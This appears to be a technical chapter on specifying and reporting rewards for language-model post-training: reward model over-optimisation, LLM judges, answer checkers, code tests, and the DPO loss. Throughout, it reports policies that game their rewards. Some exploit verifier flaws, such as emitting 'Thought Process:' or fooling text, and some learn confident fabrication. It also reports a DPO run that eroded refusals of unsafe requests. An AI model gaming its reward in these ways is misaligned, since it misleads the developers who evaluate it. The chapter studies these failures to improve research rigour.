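A reward model only approximates the preferences behind its labels. Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the learned score after real quality has stopped improving. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the classic study, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), as showing that training against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance under a stronger one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that the gap between the two grows predictably with the strength of optimisation.

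The KL-penalised objective shows why. Its best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reward model overrates an answer by 0.3, the error multiplies the answer's odds by 1.35 at β = 1 and by 403 at β = 0.05. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the same exponential growth in general. In a small, exactly solvable example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), true quality rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 as optimisation gets stronger, because the reward model overrates bad answers that are rare at first. If the overrated answer is already common, quality falls from the start.

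Wang and colleagues measured the effect in language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Their "gold" reward was the average of two stronger reward models. These two models also labelled the training pairs for the weaker reward models, so the labels contained no human inconsistency. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 41% to 66% of the gain in the learned score was not matched by a gain in the gold reward. Quality mostly levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

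They also compared two reward models, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.2, that had the same accuracy (79.8%) and used pairs from the same pool. The table shows how policies trained against each responded to factual questions and to questions about things that do not exist, such as invented laws and novels.

| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
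|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (SFT only) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen-based | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama-based | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (SFT only) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen-based | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama-based | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen-based and Llama-based reward models had the same accuracy, 79.8%, so accuracy could not have predicted how policies trained against them would differ. The Qwen-based model gave higher scores to confident fabrications, and policies trained against it fabricated more. Policies trained against the Llama-based model learned to explain how to look an answer up. The difference may reflect the amount of training data as well as the starting network, because the team trained the Qwen-based model on only 3,000 pairs to equalise accuracy.

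Wang and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 answers. With 5,000 training pairs, 42% of the gain in the reward model's score had no matching gain in gold reward, and this share fell to 17% with 80,000 pairs.

Other remedies have had mixed results. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the developers trained a reward model to predict an expert model's numerical scores and updated it between rounds of training, but the policy over-optimised every version within 200 steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback was harder to over-optimise.

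Averaging several reward models reduces only the errors they don't share. If J models have errors of variance σ² (here a variance, not the logistic function) and average correlation ρ, Afrin and Shihab give the variance of the averaged error as

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With four models and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.625σ², equivalent to 1.6 independent models, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5σ². Comparing the models' scores can't detect an error they all share, because that error doesn't make the scores differ. When Wang and colleagues used the lower of two models' scores, the resulting policy beat the SFT model's answers in 61.4% of comparisons, against 66.6% with a single reward model. A length penalty brought the figure down to 60.4%.

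DeepSeek used learned rewards sparingly. Of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, only the last 400 included general prompts and preference rewards, so applying the preference reward throughout would not reproduce the experiment. DeepSeek limited these steps because longer training against preference rewards risked reward hacking. In one run it reports, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, declined. For reasoning problems, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models entirely, citing reward hacking and the resources needed to retrain them.

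Over-optimised runs can look successful in the training logs. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached a higher reward than the others, even after the KL penalty. But a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the policy had begun to run words together without spaces. Papers that plot the learned reward therefore also need to plot scores from human raters, a verifier or an independent judge.

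### Does benchmark accuracy predict training results?

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported a correlation of 0.77 between scores on its benchmark and results after training. Malik and colleagues examined two uses of a reward model separately. For best-of-N sampling, where the reward model picks one of several finished answers, they tested 113 reward models on 16 answers per prompt. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87.

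Reinforcement learning gave a different picture. The team trained Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO against 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks, on which the untrained policy scored 54.1. These five runs show the pattern:

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
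| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, three epochs | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, control with a very low score | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy. Among reward models that shared the policy's lineage and were trained on similar prompts, those scoring from about 50 to 69 produced nearly the same result. A very low score did predict failure. Malik and colleagues conclude that teams should copy the recipe of a good reward model and apply it to their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the top-ranked checkpoint.

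Wang and colleagues found no such benefit when the policy and reward model came from the same family. Their reward models scored answers from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher, but policies exploited related and unrelated reward models equally. The two studies differ in model size, measure of success and data; Wang and colleagues drew equal shares of answers from every family. Data can't fully explain the different results, because Malik and colleagues' policy still scored 56.4 with a Llama-based reward model trained only on the Tülu pairs, compared with about 60 with comparable Tülu-based reward models. How much a reward model's lineage matters is unsettled, so papers should report it.

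Ranking accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although mistakes differ in their effect on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show in a simplified setting that the push on an answer is roughly its current probability times its advantage. Take three possible answers with these true rewards:

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
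| Poor | 0.49 | 0.2 | −0.208 | −0.102 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.192 | 0.096 |
| Excellent | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.592 | 0.006 |

Even with perfect rewards, the mediocre answer gets 16 times the push of the excellent one, and training can stall there. If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre answer 0.2, only the excellent answer gets a positive push, so the mistake speeds up learning even though it lowers ranking accuracy. An error on an answer the policy almost never gives has hardly any effect at first. Shang and colleagues built accuracy measures that account for this. These measures usually predicted RLHF results better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

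Releasing the reward model's weights and scoring code settles many of these questions at once. With or without them, a paper should state:

- the number and source of the pairs, the models that wrote the answers, the labeller and its instructions, and the rules for ties, filtering and length;
- the starting checkpoint, loss, learning rate, epochs, seed, head initialisation and maximum length;
- the exact text scored, including whether it contains the chain of thought, the token whose score counts, and the reward for unfinished answers;
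- the normalisation and the weight of each reward term, with the mean and standard deviation of scores on the starting policy's answers;
- accuracy on held-out pairs, including pairs of answers from the policy itself;
- the training steps that used the learned reward, any retraining of the reward model, and an independent measure of quality over the same steps.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a chain of thought, so it can penalise an answer that is correct by luck or show where an argument went wrong. The step labels it requires can come from annotators, who mark each step as sound or faulty, or from a program that has a model continue from each step many times and records how often it reaches the correct answer. The second kind of label measures how promising a step is for that model, so a false step may get a high label if the model is strong enough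 to recover from it.

Training usually also needs a rule for combining the step scores. Suppose answer A has steps scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, and answer B has four steps scored 0.7. A ranks higher by the mean (0.75 against 0.70), but B ranks higher by the minimum (0.7 against 0.3) and the product (0.24 against 0.22). Summing the scores favours longer answers, so ten steps at 0.7 outscore four at 0.9.

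For a reward model that scores individual steps, a paper has to give the same details as for an ordinary reward model and also explain how it divides text into steps (at line breaks, for instance), who or what labelled the steps, and how it combines the step scores. If a program made the labels, the paper should specify which model generated the continuations and how many it generated per step. It should also say whether each step's score affects only that step's tokens or the whole answer.

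### Language-model judges and rubrics

A team can prompt an existing language model to grade each rollout instead of training a reward model, often using a rubric, or list of weighted criteria. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers. The judge model compares each answer with each of the others, for 56 ordered comparisons, and scores it on every criterion. The total is the weighted sum of the criterion scores. An answer gains 2 points for beating another by at least a set threshold and 1 point for a narrower win, and loses the same amounts for defeats. Its reward is the sum of these points.

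The team then varied only the rule for combining the criteria while training Qwen3-8B.

| Rule for combining criteria | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.0 |
| Veto by hard rules | 53.7 |
| Emphasis on the lowest-scoring criterion | 54.0 |
| Equal weights | 58.0 |
| Weights proposed by GPT-4o | 58.6 |
| Equal weights, adjusted in training towards criteria with room to improve | 60.0 |

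The gap of about five points between the veto and the fixed weights is large. The paper's own contribution on this model is the last 1.4 points, a difference that changing the random seed can produce in other training runs, although the new rule also did better on two other models. The description "we used rubric rewards" could apply to any of the trained rows.

Judges also disagree with one another. For the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o label the answers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet check them. They discarded about 30% of the items because the two models disagreed. They also found that judges asked for a rating from 1 to 10 often give several answers the same number. Under GRPO, a prompt whose rollouts all get the same rating gives no training signal.

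A paper that uses a language model as a judge must name the model's exact version, since a provider can update or withdraw a hosted model. It should print the whole prompt, as DeepSeek did for the judge it used to compare answers with reference solutions when selecting R1's SFT data. It should also report the number of judgments averaged and the temperature, because above zero the same answer can get a different grade each time. If the judge compares pairs of answers, the paper should give their order.

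The code may fail to extract a score from the judge's reply if the judge breaks the requested format, runs out of tokens or refuses to discuss the prompt. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts get 0.8 and the sixteenth gets 0 because the judge's reply was unreadable. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.75 gives the first 15 rollouts an advantage of 0.05 and the sixteenth an advantage of −0.75, whatever its quality. Retrying the judge or excluding the rollout would avoid this, so the paper should state how often parsing failed and what reward the code assigned when it did.

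## Specifying a reward computed by rules

A program determines which answers count as correct. It extracts a final answer from the rollout, normalises it by removing things like spaces and LaTeX commands, compares it with a reference answer, and handles failures at any of these steps. For code, it runs tests instead of comparing answers. Two teams can make different choices at every step and both report that "a correct answer gets a reward of 1", so that description alone is not enough to reproduce the reward.

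### One answer, several checkers

Suppose the reference answer is 0.5 and a rollout ends with "The probability is 1/2, or 50%." A program that takes the last number extracts 50 and rejects the answer, while one that looks only inside a LaTeX box finds nothing. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

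Whether an extracted answer of 1/2 matches 0.5 depends on how the program compares answers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checkers on reference answers rewritten without changing their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was an error. The table shows three of the four, along with plain exact matching.

| Checker | Method | Does 1/2 match 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Compares characters | No |
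| String normaliser from DeepSeek's mathematics code | Standardises the notation, then compares characters | Only if its rules cover the pair; it rejected 25% of fraction–decimal rewrites |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | Parses both answers and compares them | Usually; it rejected 19% of these rewrites |
| Three-step cascade | Tries an exact match, then numbers within 0.01%, then symbolic algebra | Yes, if it can parse both answers |

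The numerical tolerance is another choice. The cascade rejects 0.333 when the reference answer is 1/3, because the two differ by 0.1%. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a model for Indian entrance exams with a tolerance of 1%, which accepts 0.333 but also accepts any number from 495 to 505 when the reference answer is 500. That range is reasonable for a physics measurement but not for a counting problem. Even the cascade's tighter tolerance accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller.

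Most of the errors Xin found had simpler causes. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the rejections by Math-Verify's default configuration, which could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. In a similar example from *TinyV* (2025), a checker rejects an interval because the model wrote ∞ where the reference had +∞.

The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of all the rewrites. Two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of them, so naming Math-Verify without its configuration doesn't specify a reward. These figures aren't error rates for training, because models produce such rewrites less often than the test did.

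### The cost of a missed correct answer

Suppose GRPO samples 8 answers to a problem and 2 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has a normalised advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73. If the checker misgrades one answer, the mean and standard deviation change, which changes the advantages of all 8 answers.

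| Answer | No mistake | One correct answer missed | One wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, rewarded | +1.73 | +2.65 | +1.29 |
| Correct, missed | – | −0.38 | – |
| Wrong, accepted | – | – | +1.29 |
| Wrong, rejected | −0.58 | −0.38 | −0.77 |

A correct answer that the checker misses gets the same advantage as the wrong ones, so training makes all its tokens less likely, including any sound reasoning. The other correct answer is reinforced more strongly than it would be if the checker had accepted both. If the two differ only in notation, the policy learns to prefer the notation that the checker accepts.

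If a group of rollouts has only two correct answers and the checker rejects both, all rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem. This may happen more often than it would if the checker's errors were independent. *Checking the Checkers* cites a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight rollouts, though shared difficulty may explain part of it.

Averaged over many answers, the effect depends on two rates. If a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, a correct answer gets the reward with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a. The expected difference is

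$$J = 1-a-b$$

On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was 0.50.

If the errors are random, theory predicts slower learning as J falls towards 0, no learning at 0 and collapse below it. The experiments in the same review only partly match this prediction. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

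### Errors of rules and of models

Rule-based checkers make systematic errors. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran three of them on answers from a strong reasoning model, using GPT-4o labels that they had validated against human judgments. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on the hardest dataset. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. A checker's error rate measured at the start of training may therefore understate its error rate at the end.

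The usual remedy is a hybrid verifier, which uses a language model to recheck answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with rule-based and hybrid rewards and compared the best checkpoints. The hybrid raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by 25.7%. A different seed alone could produce a gap of 2.3 points, but the hybrid also scored higher with two other training sets, including by 3.6 points on general science questions.

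Fine-tuning the hybrid's language model to judge answers better made it more accurate on stored answers but worse as a reward. During training, the policy learned to produce text that the verifier mistook for a correct answer, and the best checkpoint scored only 55.6. In separate tests, empty characters and garbled text fooled verifiers that write out their reasoning, while verifiers that output only a verdict were notably more robust. Accuracy on stored answers therefore can't show that a verifier is safe to train against.

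The choice of checker can also matter very little. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school and competition mathematics with five rewards, ranging from exact match to a 72-billion-parameter judge. For every trained model, the share of problems solved within 32 attempts was 28 to 33 percentage points higher than for the original, whichever of the five methods graded the answers.

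The reference answer can be wrong too. Rastogi and colleagues kept a question only if a larger model reached the reference answer at least once, in up to three rounds of 1, 4 and 16 attempts. This is a weak check for multiple-choice questions. With four options, 16 random guesses have a 99% chance of matching the reference answer at least once, even if that answer is wrong.

### A preregistered study of leaky code tests

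Unlike answer checkers, code tests usually err by accepting wrong programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) is a controlled study of how this affects training. It used 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. One group of runs rewarded programs that passed these original tests. The other replaced them with about 105 additional tests per task from MBPP+, an extended version. Both groups used the same models, tasks, seeds and other settings, with five seeds and 400 GRPO steps per group. Zhang fixed the main comparison in advance, including the rule that a loss of less than 1.5 points would be acceptable.

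The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. Runs with the original tests ended with 8.37 points more training reward, but scored 0.20 points lower on 292 held-out tasks graded with the additional tests (90% interval for the gap, −0.42 to 0.74). The interval's upper limit was below the margin for this model and for two others, from the DeepSeek and Llama families.

Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the additional ones. About 48% (interval 36% to 61%) had real bugs that the original tests missed. In the other cases, the additional tests were often at fault because they rejected correct code or used invalid inputs, so a stricter set of tests is not necessarily correct. The estimate was 69% at first and fell as Zhang corrected the rules for judging these cases.

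The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests stayed flat during training, and the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong code. Before training, Zhang had sampled 16 programs per task and measured how often the original tests accepted a program that the additional ones rejected. This rate predicted where the errors would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The check needs no training, so any team that rewards code could run it and publish the results.

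The study shows that training reward can overstate a model's ability by several points without any visible cheating. It doesn't show that leaky tests are harmless, because its models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and five seeds are too few to reliably detect a true loss between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

### Errors that a policy can exploit

Other verifier errors have ruined training runs. *Checking the Checkers* describes a language-model judge that accepted generic openings as correct answers. A policy trained against this judge produced only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. In another experiment, researchers made a checker accept any answer that contained the word "python". The policy's final accuracy on simple arithmetic was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker did not have this flaw.

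This may be because these tricks worked on every prompt, whereas a leaky test suite accepts a different wrong program for each task. *Wrong the Same Way* tested the idea on single-digit multiplication, with a model small enough that the probability of every answer could be computed. The checker accepted exactly one wrong answer per prompt, so its error rate was constant, but the number of prompts that shared a wrong answer varied. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of rewarded answers. This share fell to 2.5% when each prompt had its own wrong answer and ended at 16.0% when all 64 prompts shared one.

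Because all prompts share the model's weights, a wrong answer that the checker accepts on one prompt becomes more likely on every prompt, and one that it rejects becomes less likely. The upward result was unstable, since one of the ten seeds collapsed and the median stayed below the starting value. The overall pattern was more robust, holding at every learning rate at which training converged. Two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

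In addition to an error rate, a paper should therefore describe the wrong answers that the rules accept, especially any text that earns a reward on many prompts.

### When the reward code fails

Reward code can crash, time out or lose its connection to a sandbox, an isolated environment for running generated programs. The training library must then substitute something for the missing reward. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) read the code of 50 repositories as it stood in April 2026 and found different substitutes.

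| Library | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers | The reward function raises an exception | The reward is 0 |
| TRL | A reward function returns no value | The code stores "not a number" and ignores it when adding up rewards |
| open-r1 | The sandbox fails | Every program in the batch gets 0 |
| verl, in one of its reward managers | The check times out | The reward is 0 |
| Trinity-RFT | A rollout times out | The code marks the result as failed, but the next stage doesn't check the mark |

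A substituted zero is identical to the reward for a wrong answer. If the check crashes on one of the two correct answers in the earlier example, that answer gets an advantage of −0.38, and the other seven advantages change as well.

According to the *TRL documentation*, the built-in accuracy reward in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, returns no value when it can't parse the reference answer, so that training skips the example. But Hugging Face's recipe for DeepSeek's R1-Zero adds a format reward to the accuracy reward. If the sum ignores the missing accuracy value, only the format reward remains, and the policy trains on that problem for its formatting alone. If there is no second reward, a sum that ignores missing values comes to 0, which looks like a wrong answer unless later code catches it.

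Errors that let wrong answers pass are harder to notice than errors that reject correct ones, because the scores look good. Fetanat audited the study's own reward code and found that it never ran the tests for two benchmarks. It only defined the tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and stored the other benchmark's tests as text. A program could also pass by returning an object whose equality check always returned true. Fetanat withdrew the affected results and dropped the models trained with this code. Testing the checker on a few deliberately wrong programs before training would have exposed the problem.

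### Rewards with several terms

Most recipes reward more than correctness. A format term checks that the reasoning and the answer are inside the required tags, a language term keeps the chain of thought in one language, and a length term discourages answers that are too short or too long. Adding the terms has a different effect from multiplying them, even when each term is 0 or 1.

| Answer | Sum | Product |
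|---|---|---|
| Correct, well formatted | 2 | 1 |
| Correct, badly formatted | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | 0 | 0 |

If the format and correctness rewards are added, the policy can learn the format from problems it can't yet solve, but it can also be rewarded for well-formatted wrong answers. Multiplying the two rewards prevents this, but a correct answer with a missing tag then earns nothing.

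*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) defines a reward as a sum and gives all the weights. An answer gets 3.0 for matching the required format exactly. Each of four tags adds 0.5 if it appears exactly once and subtracts 1.0 if it is missing or duplicated. The final number gets 3.0 if it is exactly right, less if it is close, −1.5 if it is wrong and −2.5 if the program can't read it.

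A perfectly formatted correct answer therefore gets 3.0 + 2.0 + 3.0 = 8.0, and a perfectly formatted wrong answer gets 3.5. Because GRPO compares answers only within a group, the wrong answer's positive total matters only relative to the other rewards in its group. If the group also contains a correct answer that lacks one tag, that answer gets 0 for the exact format, 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 for the tags and, if the program can still find the number, 3.0 for the answer. Its total is also 3.5, so the reward does not favor it over the wrong answer.

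Ahmadi and colleagues had a language model write 50 additional reward terms and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with each. Adding five or more of the best terms raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.609 to as much as 0.795 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They selected the best terms using the same test questions, so the gain is probably overstated. Adding five randomly chosen terms instead lowered the score to 0.047.

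Aryabhata 2 uses a product of accuracy and format. With accuracy alone, the policy often stopped right after its reasoning and gave students a bare answer. When the developers left the reasoning unconstrained, it could become extremely long or go round in loops. The format term multiplies two factors:

- The first depends on the length of the final answer. It is 0 below 100 characters, 0.6 from 100, 0.8 from 250 and 1 from 500.
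- The second depends on the final answer's share ρ of all the text. It is ρ/0.3 below 30%, 1 from 30% to 70%, and (1 − ρ)/0.3 above that.

Suppose a correct final answer of 400 characters follows 7,600 characters of reasoning. Its length factor is 0.8. The answer makes up 5% of the text, so the second factor is 0.17 and the reward is 0.13. The same answer after 800 characters of reasoning would get 0.8. A reader told only that the model has "a format reward" would not expect long reasoning to reduce the reward by a factor of six. This penalty may help explain why Aryabhata 2 writes up to 64% fewer tokens than the model it started from.

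A policy can satisfy one term of the reward at the expense of another. In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in languages other than English. Their reward combined terms for accuracy, language and format with a repetition penalty, added to stop the policy from padding its answers. In Spanish, reinforcement learning raised the share of SmolLM3-3B's answers in the right language from 78.3% to 100%, while the model's average on mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 56.0 to 54.1. In Italian, both improved. A plot of the total reward alone could hide this trade-off, so papers should plot each term separately.

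### Truncated answers

A rollout that reaches the token limit usually has no final answer. Suppose that in a group of 8 rollouts, 4 are correct, 2 are wrong and 2 were cut off, and that the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. The code could treat the 2 cut-off rollouts in at least three ways.

| Treatment | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
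| Reward of 0, but left out of the loss | +0.50 | −0.50 | No update |
| Left out of the mean and the loss | +0.33 | −0.67 | No update |

The first treatment discourages long reasoning even when it was heading towards a correct answer. The other two remove that pressure, but they also remove a reason to finish within the token limit. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which leaving out truncated answers helped when the limit was low but not when it was high. Rastogi and colleagues leave them out of the optimisation, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, but the term "masking" alone doesn't make clear whether the group mean still includes them. Some recipes instead subtract an explicit length penalty, and a paper that uses one must state its size and the length at which it starts.

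### The minimum to report

The best specification is the reward code itself, at a fixed revision and with the exact versions of the libraries it calls. A written description lets readers check that the code does what its developers intended, but it can't replace the code. The example entries below are invented.

| Item | Example of a sufficient entry |
|---|---|
| Extraction | Contents of the last LaTeX box; 0 if there is none |
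| Comparison | Math-Verify, with version and configuration; numerical tolerance of 0.01%, not applied to integers |
| Code tests | Number and source of tests per task; reward only if all pass |
| Terms and weights | Accuracy (0 or 1) plus 0.1 × format (0 or 1), with the full format rule |
| Time and token limits | 5 seconds per comparison, 10 seconds per program, 16,384 tokens per rollout |
| Failures | One retry, then exclusion from the group mean and the loss; 0.3% of rollouts affected |
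| Measured errors | Wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected, at the start and end of training |

The last item requires people to label a sample of the policy's own answers without seeing the checker's verdicts. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) is a good example. It tested its verifier on 1,200 cases, and two annotators independently judged 200 of them without seeing the verdicts or the expected labels. Across all 1,200 cases, the verifier rejected six correct outputs, all of which were identical surfaces divided into different meshes.

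The sample must include enough wrong answers as well as correct ones. If a checker rejects all 200 wrong answers in a sample, its true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The labelled sample from the end of training matters most, because the policy may learn to exploit a checker error that was rare at first.

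## Specifying preference pairs and the DPO loss

DPO is harder to reproduce than it looks. A training script needs little more than a file of preference pairs and one loss function, but the loss depends only on how the likelihoods of the two answers in a pair change relative to each other. The loss can fall even as the chosen answer becomes less likely, and the same value of β can have very different effects in two papers.

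### From the penalised objective to the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the KL-penalised objective of RLHF. For a single prompt x, a policy π scores

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

The best policy again gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times the exponential of r/β. Dividing by the sum of these products, Z(x), makes the probabilities add up to 1:

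$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

With this reward, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is 0 only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which no computer can evaluate. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy π_θ in place of π\* gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r:

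$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the implicit reward. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, the best policy gave the right answer 73% of the time. The implicit rewards are then log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62. They differ by 1, as the true rewards do, and each is lower than the true reward by log Z(x) = 0.62.

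DPO and RLHF therefore have the same ideal solution, but the derivation doesn't cover training that doesn't reach it. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) points out that no theorem links a given fall in the DPO loss to a rise in expected reward.

The reference model is also part of the method. Rafailov and colleagues assume that it generated the answers in the pairs. When the model that generated the answers in a public dataset is unavailable, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use it as the reference. Two teams using the same pairs and β can therefore start from different reference models if only one takes this step.

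### One pair under several losses

Suppose the chosen answer has 400 tokens and a log-probability of −200 under the reference model, while the rejected answer has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −210. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are initially 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693.

Some steps later, the log-probabilities are −205 for the chosen answer and −235 for the rejected one. The changes are −5 and −25, so with β = 0.1 the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −2.5. Their difference is 2, and the loss has dropped to 0.127, but the chosen answer is about 148 times less likely than before. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen by 5 and the rejected answer's had fallen by 15.

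The DPO gradient pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down with equal weight, β(1 − σ(d)), where d is the difference between the implicit rewards. For this pair, the weight falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.012, so later updates will do little to restore the chosen answer's probability. The weighting is still useful, since Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without it could make the model degenerate.

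Some recipes divide each log-ratio by the length of its answer. The changes per token are then −5/400 and −25/100, which differ by 0.2375. With β = 0.1, the loss after training is 0.681, almost unchanged, and β would have to be about 8.4 to bring it back to 0.127. In the standard loss, β = 5 would give this pair a scaled difference of 100 and a gradient of practically zero. Copying a paper's β but not its length rule can therefore stop training almost completely.

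The table compares the standard loss with some common changes to it.

| Loss | At the start | After both answers became less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.127 |
| Averaged per token, β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.681 |
| Averaged per token, β = 5 | 0.693 | 0.266 |
| Standard, plus the chosen answer's negative log-likelihood per token | 1.193 | 0.639 |
| Standard, anchored with λ = 5 | 0.693 | 0.974 |

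The last row uses a variant called DPOP. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls below its reference value, DPOP multiplies the drop by λ and subtracts the result from the difference between the log-ratios. Only this loss goes up when the chosen answer becomes less likely. Averaging per token reduces the influence of length but doesn't stop both answers from losing probability.

### Likelihood displacement

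*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls while the loss also falls. If the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers must become more likely, and these may be better or worse.

In their simplest experiments, they trained a model on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs, but variants such as "yes" gained probability, which is harmless. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs that favoured refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4%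 to 33.4%.

Their analysis traces the effect to pairs that the model represents in similar ways. They measure similarity with the hidden embeddings, the internal vectors from which the model predicts each next token. If H_c and H_r are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

Pairs with high scores contributed most to the displacement. Removing them prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding a likelihood term to the loss. The vectors come from the model being trained, so another checkpoint would give a different list of pairs to remove. A paper that uses this filter must therefore name the checkpoint and the cut-off. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average likelihood of both chosen and rejected answers also fell on held-out pairs.

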